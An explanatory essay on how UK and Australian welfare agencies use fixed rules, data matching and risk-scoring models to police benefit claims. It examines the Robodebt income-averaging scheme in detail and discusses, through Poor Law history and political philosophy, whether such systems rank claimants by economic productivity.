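# Welfare and benefits algorithms that treat economic productivity as a measure of worth

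## How benefits are decided and where algorithms come in

Welfare benefits are payments that a government makes to people because of their income, age, health or family situation. Agencies must decide who qualifies, how much each claimant (a person who applies for or receives a benefit) should get, and whether past payments were right. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) alone pays about 24.3 million people. Computers have long calculated payments, and many agencies now also use them to choose which claimants to check, compare records between offices, and issue demands for repayment. *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019), a report by the United Nations' independent expert on the subject, calls the result the "digital welfare state".

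Most benefits rest on one of three kinds of entitlement. A means-tested benefit goes to people whose income and savings are low enough. Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, is one: it helps with living costs for those out of work or in low-paid work. A contributory benefit depends on a record of paying in. To draw the UK State Pension, a person must have reached pension age, currently 66 and rising, and have enough qualifying years of National Insurance, the UK's social insurance scheme. A universal benefit goes to everyone in a category, whatever their income. Child Benefit comes close. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Parliament's spending watchdog, broadly any UK resident responsible for a child under 16 can claim it, as can those responsible for a 16- to 19-year-old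 still in full-time school-level education. (Higher earners pay some or all of it back through tax.)

The type of benefit matters because the agency needs up-to-date facts for every condition. A pensioner's contribution record seldom changes, but a Universal Credit award depends on the month's wages, savings, rent and children, and on whether the claimant lives with a partner. Targeting benefits by need therefore makes errors more likely. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts overpayments at 8.5% of Universal Credit spending and 0.2% of State Pension spending in the year to March 2026.

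### Three kinds of tool

The simplest tool is a fixed rule, such as "if savings exceed this limit, reduce the award", which software applies to every claim. Data matching compares records held by different agencies, such as declared income and tax records, and lists the differences. Of these tools, only statistical models use machine learning. Developers supply old claims and their outcomes, and a program finds which combinations of characteristics were associated with bad outcomes. The model then gives each new claim a risk score, a number that estimates how likely the claim is to be wrong.

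A few terms recur in any discussion of these tools.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Any wrong payment or wrong information | A pensioner forgets to mention a savings account |
| Fraud | A wrong claim that someone makes on purpose | A claimant hides cash earnings to keep a full award |
| False positive | A flag, check or charge against someone whose claim was right | A Belfast mother flies out on holiday, comes home by way of Dublin, and loses Child Benefit because no return flight shows |
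| False negative | A wrong claim that the system misses | A couple claim as two single people and no check picks them out |
| Threshold | The score above which the system flags a case | With a threshold of 0.8, a request scoring 0.79 goes straight through and one scoring 0.81 waits for a caseworker |
| Base rate | The share of all claims that are in fact wrong | 24 in every 100 Universal Credit claims |
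| Label | The recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict | "Caseworker rejected this request" |
| Proxy | Something an agency measures in place of the thing it cares about | Flight records, in place of where a family lives |

The share of flags that are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the proportion of claims that are wrong. Suppose a tool flags 80% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones. Among 100,000 Universal Credit claims, 24,000 of them wrong, it would flag 19,200 wrong claims and 3,800 correct ones, so about one flag in six would be a false positive. DWP finds only 4 in 100 claims wrong for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Among 100,000 of those claims, the same tool would flag 3,200 wrong claims and 4,800 correct ones, so three flags in five would be false positives. Raising the threshold for a flag would prevent some of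 these but miss more wrong claims.

### One claim from application to appeal

People who apply for Universal Credit wait weeks for their first payment, so some ask for an advance. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record published in December 2025, describes a statistical model that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to estimate the probability that each advance request is fraudulent. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests. If a request scores high, DWP refers it to a caseworker and withholds payment until the caseworker responds. To keep caseworkers from presuming guilt, DWP does not show them the score or tell them that a model made the referral, and it also sends them some randomly chosen requests. DWP reports that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection and that legitimate requests it flags are typically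 paid a day late. The model's weakness is that it was trained on officials' conclusions about earlier requests, so any misjudgements they made were treated as facts.

Fixed rules largely decide whether she qualifies for Universal Credit itself, because legislation sets the conditions and the formula. Data matching can also play a part, sometimes in the claimant's favour. *Leveraging technology and data advances to improve social programme coverage*, a survey by the OECD group of mostly rich countries, describes agencies that link their databases to assess eligibility automatically and in some cases enrol people. Fixed rules can still go badly wrong. Ontario spent 290 million Canadian dollars on a system that automated eligibility decisions, and in 2015 the province's auditor reported 1,132 cases of error involving about 140 million dollars. Alston notes that caseworkers reportedly resorted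 to subterfuge to ensure claimants were treated fairly.

Once a claimant is enrolled, software recalculates her award each month by applying a fixed rule to the wages her employer reports to the tax authority. Alston lists this system among those whose errors or failures caused major problems for large numbers of people.

Months later DWP may check her claim again. Its largest checking programme, Targeted Case Review, uses no machine learning to choose cases. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), simple rules pick out circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error, and DWP adds some claims at random. If her claim is chosen, she has two weeks to send in evidence, mostly online, before a telephone interview. If she misses the deadline, DWP may suspend her payments. Reviewers checked 1.15 million claims between August 2022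 and March 2025. In the last of those years they found errors in 20% of claims, against 24% in the random sample that DWP draws for its national statistics. DWP explains the lower rate by saying that the review looks for large errors, while the sample counts any above 10 pence. This is a reasonable explanation, but it makes it hard to tell from the two rates whether targeting works better than choosing claims at random.

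If the reviewer concludes that the claimant received too much, the excess becomes a debt. Software can calculate the debt and deduct it from later payments. DWP's figures show recoveries of about £1.2 billion in the year to March 2026. Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm at this stage by automatically raising debts based on averaged income.

A claimant can ask for a reconsideration and then appeal to an independent tribunal. Algorithms are rarely used directly at this stage, but those used earlier affect what she has to disprove. For advances, DWP offers the ordinary right of appeal and no separate process for challenging the model. The caseworker does not know that a model sent the case, so cannot tell her.

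### Harm without machine learning

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, set out to find families who had moved abroad and kept claiming it. The Home Office matched airline records against the list of claimants and told HMRC which of them seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the records show an intention to travel, so a passenger who cancels can still appear to have left.

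A 2024 pilot had gone fairly well. Experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped anyone still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC could not get those staff for the full rollout, so it used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. It also searched back five years instead of the pilot's one. HMRC then opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended each family's payments, before hearing from them. For trips to most other European countries, it sent claimants a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions.

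By October 2025 so many eligible families had lost payments that HMRC stopped opening new enquiries, restored a simplified payroll check and apologised. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told the chair of the Treasury Committee in a letter that, of about 23,700 closed cases, some 14,400 claimants had been eligible all along. In Northern Ireland, where many people fly out and come home across the land border, 744 of 826 had been eligible. HMRC had by then let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so the true share of false positives may be a little lower, though it is still likely to be more than half. These errors arose because HMRC relied on two lists, left out a check and stopped payments before establishing whether people were eligible.

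### The official figure for fraud and error

Each year DWP estimates how much it has overpaid and underpaid by examining a sample of claims in detail and scaling up the results. In the year to March 2026 it paid out £308.6 billion and overpaid an estimated 3.2% of this, or £9.9 billion. Fraud accounted for £6.8 billion, claimant error for £2.0 billion and official error, meaning mistakes or delays by government bodies, for £1.1 billion. It underpaid an estimated £1.2 billion, or 0.4%, all through official error.

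DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if the claimant should have understood the effect on the award and there is evidence or suspicion of intent, so the fraud figure can include cases that reviewers only suspected and no court has confirmed. The distinction between claimant error and official error is also disputed. In the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the head of the office objects that DWP sometimes blames claimants for failing to declare another benefit that its own records already show. The headline figure excludes a further £3.7 billion that claimants missed out on through their own mistakes, which DWP publishes separately as "unfulfilled eligibility".

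### Why agencies adopt these tools

Agencies use algorithms partly because caseloads are large and there are too few staff to handle them. DWP once required every new Universal Credit claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance, but the model and other data checks let it drop that requirement. In 2023-24, DWP concluded that it could not recruit enough reviewers for Targeted Case Review while also staffing a growing benefit system. It hired a contractor, which had about 2,600 people on the work by January 2025.

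DWP is under constant pressure over fraud. The public auditor has qualified its accounts for 38 years running, a formal finding that too much of the spending did not go where Parliament intended. Ministers also answer for the overpayment rate in public. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Lilian Greenwood, replying for the government, credited "data and analytics", among other measures, with keeping it on track to meet the Office for Budget Responsibility's official forecast of a 2.8% overpayment rate by 2028-29.

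The tools are also expected to save money. The Treasury has given the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) £6.7 billion of dedicated funding over nine years on the understanding that the work will cut benefit spending, and official forecasts already assume those savings. When DWP planned Targeted Case Review in 2021, it expected the programme to save £2 billion; it now expects £13.6 billion by March 2030. HMRC projected a return of £14 for every pound it spent on the travel-data exercise, while government usually looks for £3. Machine learning is a small part of this. DWP told MPs that its advances model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by catching about 7,000 requests, though it credits its wider controls with preventing far more. Targeted Case Review, which uses simple rules and thousands of human reviewers, saved an estimated £581 million over the same years and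 cost about £358 million.

Alston argues that governments frequently overstate fraud and give it "a wholly disproportionate focus". The UK is a poor example of overstatement, since £6.8 billion is a lot of money and the estimate rests on a proper sample, but it is a better example of disproportionate focus. DWP judges its counter-fraud work mainly by estimated savings. HMRC could say how much public money it had protected, but could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited on average for their payments to restart.

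Critics cite facts like these to argue more broadly that welfare algorithms end up valuing people by what they earn or what they cost the state. In their view, a pound recovered counts as a success, while the harm to someone wrongly cut off hardly counts.

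## What it means to measure a person's worth by productivity

People who say that a welfare system measures worth by productivity mean different things. Some object to a stated rule that makes support depend on work. Some object to a score that rises with a person's likely earnings or falls with the money she is likely to cost. Others object that an agency counts the money it saves but not what claimants lose. A system can do one of these things without doing the others.

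An agency treats productivity as a measure of worth if it gives one of two people in equal need less support, or takes less care to avoid harming her, because she earns less, will probably earn less, or costs the state more. Productivity here means what the market pays for a person's work, and worth means how much her interests count when officials make decisions that affect her. This definition is rough, because it would also cover any rule that cuts the benefits of people who refuse to look for a job.

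### Where the evidence would be

Statutes and guidance show whether a stated rule exists, but a work condition alone does not prove that a system measures people's worth by their productivity. That depends on whom the rule exempts. A rule puts paid output ahead of need if it stops payments to a man who cannot work, or to a woman who spends the week looking after her disabled father, but it may not if it exempts them both. Payment records are also worth checking because exemptions can exist on paper and fail in practice, as has happened with some American work requirements.

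To tell whether a score treats productivity as a measure of worth, a reader can check the developers' documentation for the variables, the label, and how officials treat people with high and low scores. A simple test is to take one claimant's record, raise only her expected earnings, and run the model again. If she then gets better treatment, the higher earnings are the reason. Removing wages from the inputs does not rule out this effect, because gaps in employment, a postcode or a credit history can act as proxies.

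The clearest example comes from immigration. In *Ordinal citizenship*, the sociologist Marion Fourcade (2021) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security began in February 2020 to use credit scores and reports to help decide whether immigrants could get a green card or citizenship. The department reasoned that immigrants with low scores were more likely to need public support later, so their expected cost became a reason to exclude them. Most scores in welfare agencies work differently. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances, for instance, does not predict anyone's earnings.

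Business cases, targets and evaluations can show what an agency counted, including whether it measured what claimants lost and whether the result could have changed a decision. The absence of an HMRC figure for how long eligible families waited is suggestive, though it may only reflect bad management. Proof that an agency knew the losses and left them out of its calculations would be much stronger evidence. A declared attitude would also help. Australia's Royal Commission on Robodebt contrasted two attitudes, one of giving support willingly and with respect, and the other of regarding recipients as a drag on the economy.

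### From the Poor Law to social rights

British officials once argued openly that relief should follow the value of labour. In the early nineteenth century, many English parishes topped up wages according to family size. The economist Nassau Senior wrote most of the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834* with the reformer Edwin Chadwick. In it, he complained of a labourer who got ten shillings every Saturday because he had a family of five, not because his week's work was worth that much. Senior thought such a man had no reason to be skilled, honest or diligent.

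The remedy was the principle of "less eligibility", where "eligible" means desirable. According to the Peel Web's *Principles of a sound system of Poor Relief*, an extract from the same report, the pauper's situation must not be "really or apparently as eligible" as that of the poorest independent labourer. The commissioners argued that if paupers lived better than workers, workers would quit and join them. They confined relief to the indigent, meaning people who could not work or could not live on what their work paid. They used "poverty" to mean having to work for a bare living, which did not entitle anyone to relief.

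The reasoning behind less eligibility is about incentives, and a person could accept it while believing that paupers matter as much as anyone. But two details suggest that the principle also measured worth by productivity. The commissioners set the level of relief by the condition of the lowest-paid worker, not by what a family needs to live, and they wrote of the pauper class's "proper position" below that worker. Blame also played a part. The Peel Web's *'Less eligibility'* explains that the principle did not apply to children, whom the reformers held to be blameless.

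In *Citizenship and Social Class and other essays*, the sociologist T. H. Marshall (1950) wrote that paupers lost their personal liberty in the workhouse and, by law, any vote they had, a penalty that lasted until 1918. Relief was thus an alternative to citizenship. By contrast, he argued, the social rights of the twentieth century gave everyone a claim to a real income "not proportionate to the market value of the claimant". He saw the old wage top-ups as an early body of social rights, although he thought their practical results were disastrous. He and Senior were discussing the same payments, but they disagreed about whether a labourer's needs should determine his income.

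Fourcade uses the term "ordinal citizenship" to describe how those rights have changed since. She argues that more and more people gain access to credit, digital services and public support, but on terms that depend on their place on some scale. In her welfare example, from Australia, recipients who miss required activities collect "demerit points" that put their payments at risk. The political sociologist Christian Joppke (2021), commenting on her essay, describes a return from Marshall's status to contract, with citizenship again tied to individual merit and performance.

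Fourcade also separates merit from value. People tend to read a score as a verdict on themselves, and she cites experiments in which formal measures strengthened the belief that social positions are deserved. Yet designers mostly build scoring systems to extract value, and these systems treat people largely according to whether they can generate profits, data, savings or political advantage. Of these, a benefits agency is most obviously concerned with savings. But most of her material comes from lenders and technology companies, so her argument is more a hypothesis than a finding when applied to welfare offices. It also covers more than productivity, since a system can rank people by punctuality or obedience without considering their wages.

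### Need, desert and other neighbouring ideas

Several other ideas also explain why one person gets more than another, and critics sometimes run them together with productivity.

| Idea | What decides the outcome | An example with no ranking by productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Need | What a person lacks | A family with three children gets more than a family with one |
| Desert | What a person has done, good or bad | A government pays a pension to soldiers whom a war has injured |
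| Reciprocity | Whether a person does a fair share when able | A jobseeker must attend interviews and a full-time carer need not |
| Cost control | What the budget will bear | An agency stops duplicate payments, whoever receives them |
| Stigma | How other people regard claimants | Neighbours look down on a family that collects food parcels |
| Unlawful discrimination | A characteristic that the law protects, such as sex or race | A tool flags women more often than men with identical records |

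A tool that ranks claimants by expected wages may comply with discrimination law, because low earnings are rarely a protected characteristic, but it could break that law if the ranking puts women or disabled people at an unjustified disadvantage.

Desert is the hardest to keep separate, because the public clearly has views about who deserves help. Wim van Oorschot's *Who should get what, and why?* (2000), a study of Dutch opinion based on a 1995 survey, set out criteria that researchers now group under five headings. People see claimants as more deserving if they could not control what happened to them, if they seem grateful and compliant, if they have contributed or are trying to, if they resemble the person judging them, and if they are in real need. The study also found that some people's solidarity was more conditional than others', and linked the differences to their social position,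 their opinions of social security and their basic values. Laenen and Roosma, in *Who should get what and why?*, describe the public as "scoring" groups such as the elderly and the unemployed on these criteria, much as software might.

Of the five criteria, only past or present contribution comes close to productivity, and even that can count effort. A pensioner who has not earned a wage for twenty years may do well on all five. *The Deserving and the Undeserving* (Fink et al., 2023) reports that people tend to support transfers to those they consider unlucky and often reject them for those they consider lazy. It contrasts a middle-aged woman whose employer goes bankrupt with a young man who quits a job he dislikes. Neither is producing anything, so output cannot explain why people would judge them differently. A hostile public may therefore be judging claimants' conduct, or what it believes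 their conduct to be. Surveys of this kind cannot establish whether that judgement is fair or whether people are right about who claims benefits.

### The argument against ranking people by what they earn

The usual starting point is the distinction Kant drew between price and dignity in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity has no equivalent. Kant wrote that "skill and industry in labor have a market price". An employer who replaces one typist with another who is just as fast and accurate has lost nothing that she was paying for, but nobody can replace the typist herself in that way. A wage is a price for labour, so treating it as a measure of the labourer confuses price with dignity. Marshall makes this mistake when he refers to the market value of the claimant, even though he argues that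 social rights should not depend on it.

On one reading of Kant, it is a mistake to measure a person's worth at all. The philosopher Ralf Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that humanity has a status, not an amount of value. If so, there is no quantity to measure, and replacing earnings with a kinder index would repeat the mistake.

But Kant attributes dignity to humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality". Some people with profound intellectual disabilities may lack that capacity, and hardly anyone thinks a welfare system owes them less. To cover them, the argument needs another basis, such as community membership or need.

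Wages are a poor guide even to what people contribute. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson regards the economy as joint production, in which everyone's output depends on what others are doing. She remarks that Michael Jordan could not have scored so many baskets if nobody had swept the court. Parents and others who look after dependants without pay contribute in at least three ways. They do housework that someone would otherwise have to hire out, they raise future workers and help sick ones back to work, and they take on care duties that would otherwise keep other people from earning. A benefits system that records their productivity as zero is therefore factually wrong.

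Critics often defend carers by listing what they contribute, but this argument is weaker than it looks because it accepts that contribution is what counts. It does not protect a man whose illness leaves him unable to work or care for anyone. His claim to support has to rest on dignity, membership of society or need.

Earnings depend partly on luck, so they don't measure what a person deserves. Anderson holds that productivity attaches mainly to work roles and not to individuals, and that most wage differences reflect how much society has invested in some people's talents and how much capital each worker has to work with. A machinist whose factory closes has the same skills as before but produces nothing. A disabled person's productivity often depends on the workplace too. A wheelchair user may be highly productive in one office and unable to get into another.

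Philosophers disagree about how society should respond to bad luck. Richard Arneson (1999), replying to Anderson, sets out the view known as luck egalitarianism, which aims to remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. Anderson thinks it is insulting to compensate people for inferior talents. Both sides can still agree that a low wage doesn't prove bad character.

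The last step is a claim about what the state is for. Anderson says that citizens owe one another the conditions for standing as equals, and that people should be able to claim their share as equals, not as inferiors. Together with the earlier steps, this implies that the state should not let the price of someone's labour decide how much weight it gives her hunger. This is probably the step opponents should attack. A libertarian who thinks the state owes people only protection from force and fraud can accept the earlier claims about price, care and luck, and still regard benefits as a gift whose terms the giver may choose. Anderson replies that people without means live at the mercy of others, so a state concerned with freedom cannot ignore their poverty.

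Anderson's own account also has a gap. Course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* discuss people who could not live as social equals even with good health care, such as some who are terminally ill. The notes suggest that Anderson should concede that equality isn't everything and that humanitarian reasons also justify care. That seems right, and it would require little change to her account.

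### The reply that work pays for benefits

Anderson accepts that somebody has to produce whatever benefits buy, and says that citizens do not owe one another the freedom "to function as beach bums". Her theory normally makes the income people need depend on taking part in production, but only if they are physically able to do the work, it fits with their other duties, and they can find a job. She also rejects "workfare" that forces people into make-work for their aid and denies them a real job with a real wage. Marshall, too, made social rights conditional on the general duties of citizenship.

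The political theorist Stuart White, responding to the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, finds the same demand for reciprocity among socialists such as Leonard Hobhouse and R. H. Tawney. They directed it at the rich, opposing "functionless property", meaning a right to income that does not depend on productive service. By that standard, if a government makes tenants on benefits look for work but asks nothing of people who live on inherited rents, something other than reciprocity is probably driving its policy. The economist Nancy Folbre, also responding to Bowles and Gintis, notes that the US Federal Reserve is conditionally generous too when it arranges a bailout for private speculators in return for promises, and she calls those conditions suspicious.

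Reciprocity also limits what a person owes, whereas there is no point at which someone has been productive enough. A hospital cleaner who works full time has done her part as completely as a surgeon who earns many times more. A system based on reciprocity would treat them alike once they had done their part, as it would two jobseekers who sent every required application but had different luck. A system that measures worth by productivity would still rank the surgeon above the cleaner and the luckier jobseeker above the other.

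Budgets also limit relief, which can cost more than the people who fund it can pay. Senior's report describes this happening in Cholesbury, a Buckinghamshire parish, where the yearly sum raised for the poor rose from about £99 in 1816 to £150 in 1831. It was heading for £367 in 1832 when collection collapsed, after landlords had given up their rents and farmers their tenancies. The commissioners found no other abandoned parish, though they found many where the poor rate had cut rents by half or more. Much of their testimony came from landowners, farmers and parish officers, who had reasons to dislike the system. Even allowing for that bias, an agency that limits spending so that it can keep paying people is not ranking them by worth.

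The definition therefore needs to exclude cases where an agency gives less to someone who was able to contribute, had a real chance to do so, and declined.

### Three invented cases

Amira and Colin have both lost their jobs, and each is £60 a week short of what they need for food and heating. Amira is likely to find well-paid work soon and Colin is not. If the agency is giving out hardship money, their job prospects are irrelevant, and paying Amira more because hers are better is a clear example of what critics object to.

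Suppose instead that the agency has one place on a training course. The course would raise Amira's chance of having a job within a year from 70% to 80%, and Colin's from 20% to 35%. Amira's job would pay £36,000 and Colin's £20,000. The course would add more to Colin's chance of a job (15 percentage points against 10) but more to Amira's expected pay (£3,600 against £3,000).

Choosing Colin because the course would improve his chance of work more than Amira's involves no judgement of worth. Choosing Amira because she would add more to total wages does, at least a little, since the course would improve her chances less and she is chosen only because employers pay more for her time. An official could fairly answer that higher wages bring in more tax, some of which supports people like Colin. That is a better reason for a course meant to raise earnings than it would be for food money, but it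 is a reason to treat Amira as a source of revenue, and the agency ought to admit it.

The next system uses no wage data. It picks claims to check based on missing documents and late forms, and its managers are judged only on money saved. They consider lowering the threshold, which would flag another 1,000 claims, of which 150 are wrong. Recovering an average of £1,000 from each of those brings in £150,000, and the checks cost £100,000. The accounts show a £50,000 gain, so the managers go ahead. Meanwhile, the 850 people whose claims were right wait for suspended payments and lose, say, £300 each in late fees and borrowing. The accounts omit these losses, which total £255,000.

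This system may not, strictly speaking, measure worth by productivity. It ignores the losses of a part-time cleaner and a former surgeon alike, so it does not rank claimants against each other. Meeting the definition requires a comparison, most likely with people who claim nothing. If the same government stops a claimant's payment before asking questions, but lets a well-paid taxpayer keep her money until she has answered a query about a similar sum, it takes less care over the person who costs it more. Without evidence of that sort, the fair accusation is that the agency counts money and ignores harm, which is still serious and much easier to prove.

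In the last case, a city predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work and uses the score only to give extra help to those with the lowest chance: longer appointments, a paid placement, and money for childcare. Nobody loses a payment or takes on a new duty. A ban on predicting employment would rule this out, but the city isn't measuring worth by productivity, because the least productive people get the most help.

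Anderson's work still gives a reason for some unease. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends letters with its compensation cheques, informing "the stupid and untalented" that other people place little value on what they can offer. She objects that aid on such grounds expresses pity even if nobody sends the letters. The city could answer that its help responds to obstacles, such as a missing bus route or employers who turn away older applicants, and that it opens up real access to work, as Anderson herself wants. Whether that is true would depend on what goes into the score and what caseworkers tell people who score low.

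If the next budget ran short, managers could keep the same model but decide that the lowest scorers were a poor investment and move the help to people with middling scores, as some employment services have done with similar scores.

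## How Robodebt treated an income average as proof of debt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits that officials believed the state had overpaid. Its software took a claimant's annual wages from tax records, spread them evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had declared at the time. It did this without machine learning or risk scores. If the claimant could not explain the difference, the government treated it as a debt. The government has since admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on this calculation.

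Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, devised it, and Social Services was in charge of policy. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) is the fullest account of what they did. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the public inquiry. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

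### From a tax record to a debt

Australian law tests a claimant's income one fortnight at a time. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) explains that claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, and people with irregular work could be due a different amount each time. The tax office's records were much less detailed, giving a total for each job and the dates the employer had supplied. Employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June.

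In NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on officials' conduct by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, investigators break the method into steps:

1. Human Services obtained the claimant's annual wages from the tax office.
2. Software divided the total into equal fortnightly amounts.
3. It compared each amount with what the claimant had declared for that fortnight.
4. Where the average was higher, the department invited her to show that she had not under-reported her income.
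5. If she did not manage to, the department demanded repayment of the benefit she would not have received on the averaged income.

Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years before Robodebt. Each year its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest differences and the most likely overpayments. An officer would read the file, contact the claimant and, if that did not settle the matter, require the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers sometimes averaged income too, but only in limited circumstances and often with the claimant's agreement. Under Robodebt, the department treated a difference between the records as evidence of a debt instead of a reason to investigate.

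### A worked example

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job and has no income for the other 13. She claims Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, and correctly declares that she is earning nothing. In 2016 a single adult without children received about $528 a fortnight, so she receives $6,864 in all.

Under Newstart's income test, claimants could earn $104 a fortnight without losing any benefit. They lost 50 cents of benefit for each dollar between $104 and $254, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. The woman's annual wages were $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

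| Part of the averaged $1,000 | Rate | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| First $104 | None | $0 |
| Next $150 | 50 cents in the dollar | $75.00 |
| Remaining $746 | 60 cents in the dollar | $447.60 |
| Total | | $522.60 |

She owes nothing, but on these figures she should have received $5.40 a fortnight instead of $528. The apparent overpayment is $522.60 a fortnight, or $6,793.80 over the 13 fortnights, which is 99% of the benefit she received. The 10% penalty the department added to such debts would bring the demand to about $7,473.

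If her employer had recorded the exact dates of the job, the software would have assigned $2,000 to each fortnight she worked and nothing to the others, and no debt would have appeared. The result depended on how carefully someone in a payroll office had filled in a form meant for another purpose.

Averaging uneven pay does not always produce a false debt. A casual worker might stay on Newstart all year, earning nothing one fortnight and $400 the next. The income test reduces her benefit by $162.60 in each fortnight she works. Applied to her average income of $200, it would reduce her benefit by $48 every fortnight, or $96 for each pair. Over a year, averaging therefore makes it look as if she received too little benefit. She appears to owe money only if the agency counts the fortnights she didn't work, when the average is higher than the income she declared, and ignores the others.

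The large false debts arose when software averaged wages over the year, which counted money earned in months off benefit as income in months on it. This affected people who had worked for part of the year, since those who had earned nothing had no wages to average. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study on Austudy, a student benefit. She told the Royal Commission that the mistake was "really obvious".

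### How common uneven incomes were

Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the Royal Commission and summarised his findings in The Conversation. He looked at people who received any of five benefits between 2010-11 and 2018-19. Those benefits covered about 91% of the people the department reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

Among recipients who had income, under 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year, compared with around 5% on Newstart and Austudy and between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. More than 90% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by over $100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over $200. Most unemployed people and students also received benefits for only part of the year, as in the first example.

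These figures show that the assumption behind the calculation was false for nearly everyone it concerned. They do not show how many debts were wrong, since some people with uneven incomes had been overpaid. Whiteford adds that governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work. Robodebt then treated the resulting irregular earnings as a sign of misreporting.

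### The claimant had to disprove the debt

Under the older reviews, the department had to establish that a debt existed. Robodebt left claimants to show that they did not owe one, and they might have to account for their earnings in individual fortnights up to five years earlier. When the scheme began, the department was advising people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some claimants did not want an old boss to learn that they had been on benefits.

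The department also made it hard to ask for help. After receiving advice on "behavioural insights", the study of what prompts people to act, its staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. They also wrote "You need to tell us" in the letters without using any of the legal powers that would have made a reply compulsory.

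People could get an averaged debt in several ways. Some never saw the letter, because the department had sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. Others logged on and followed the instructions. The woman in the example would see her employer's name and the sum of $26,000, both correct, and confirm them. Nobody warned her that the department would take her answer as agreement to an average over the whole year. The debt notice that followed did not explain the sum, so she would have had trouble working out what to dispute.

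By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The department should have expected this, because only about 40% of people had made contact in its 2015 pilots. In Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission concludes from the pilots that about 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The government was planning 866,857 reviews at the time, so about 520,000 would have ended this way.

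### What the savings forecast did

The Liberal-National Coalition won office in 2013 with budget control and debt reduction second on its list of priorities. Its 2015-16 budget included a package of benefit measures that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching claimants' declared income with tax records. Officials had found 866,857 discrepancies between the two over three financial years and forecast gross savings of $1.1 billion from reviewing them, about $1,270 per discrepancy.

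The Royal Commission found two mistakes in the reasoning. A difference between records does not mean that anyone was overpaid, as the worked example shows. Officers had also already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files from each of those years, which had probably yielded most of the money, and the remaining cases were weaker and much more numerous.

The forecast also shaped how the scheme worked. The department could not review nearly 290,000 cases for each year of records, about 14 times its usual number, with an officer examining each one, so it needed claimants to do the work online without staff involvement. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot, and it had scheduled user testing of the screens for 2017. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same wages twice because it failed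 to match two versions of an employer's name.

After a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, contacting as many people in a week as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Senior managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. Throughout 2016 they reported record results to the minister and left out the problems that staff had raised.

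The savings did not materialise either. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. One of the Robodebt Royal Commission's 57 recommendations was that agencies planning such measures should document the assumptions and data behind their expected savings and show them to the finance department.

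### The legal advice

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider what a person had actually earned or received in each fortnight. In February 2015 Human Services passed this warning on to ministers in a document that described a need for new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

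Legislation would have been awkward because Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had claimed benefits years before. By 3 March the departments had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. They wrote that no legislation was necessary and that the way of assessing income would not change, which was false. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March.

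By early 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who thought officials could rely on averages "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for the 2014 advice, senior officials handed it over and explained that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let claimants correct the figures, though claimants had always been able to do so. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

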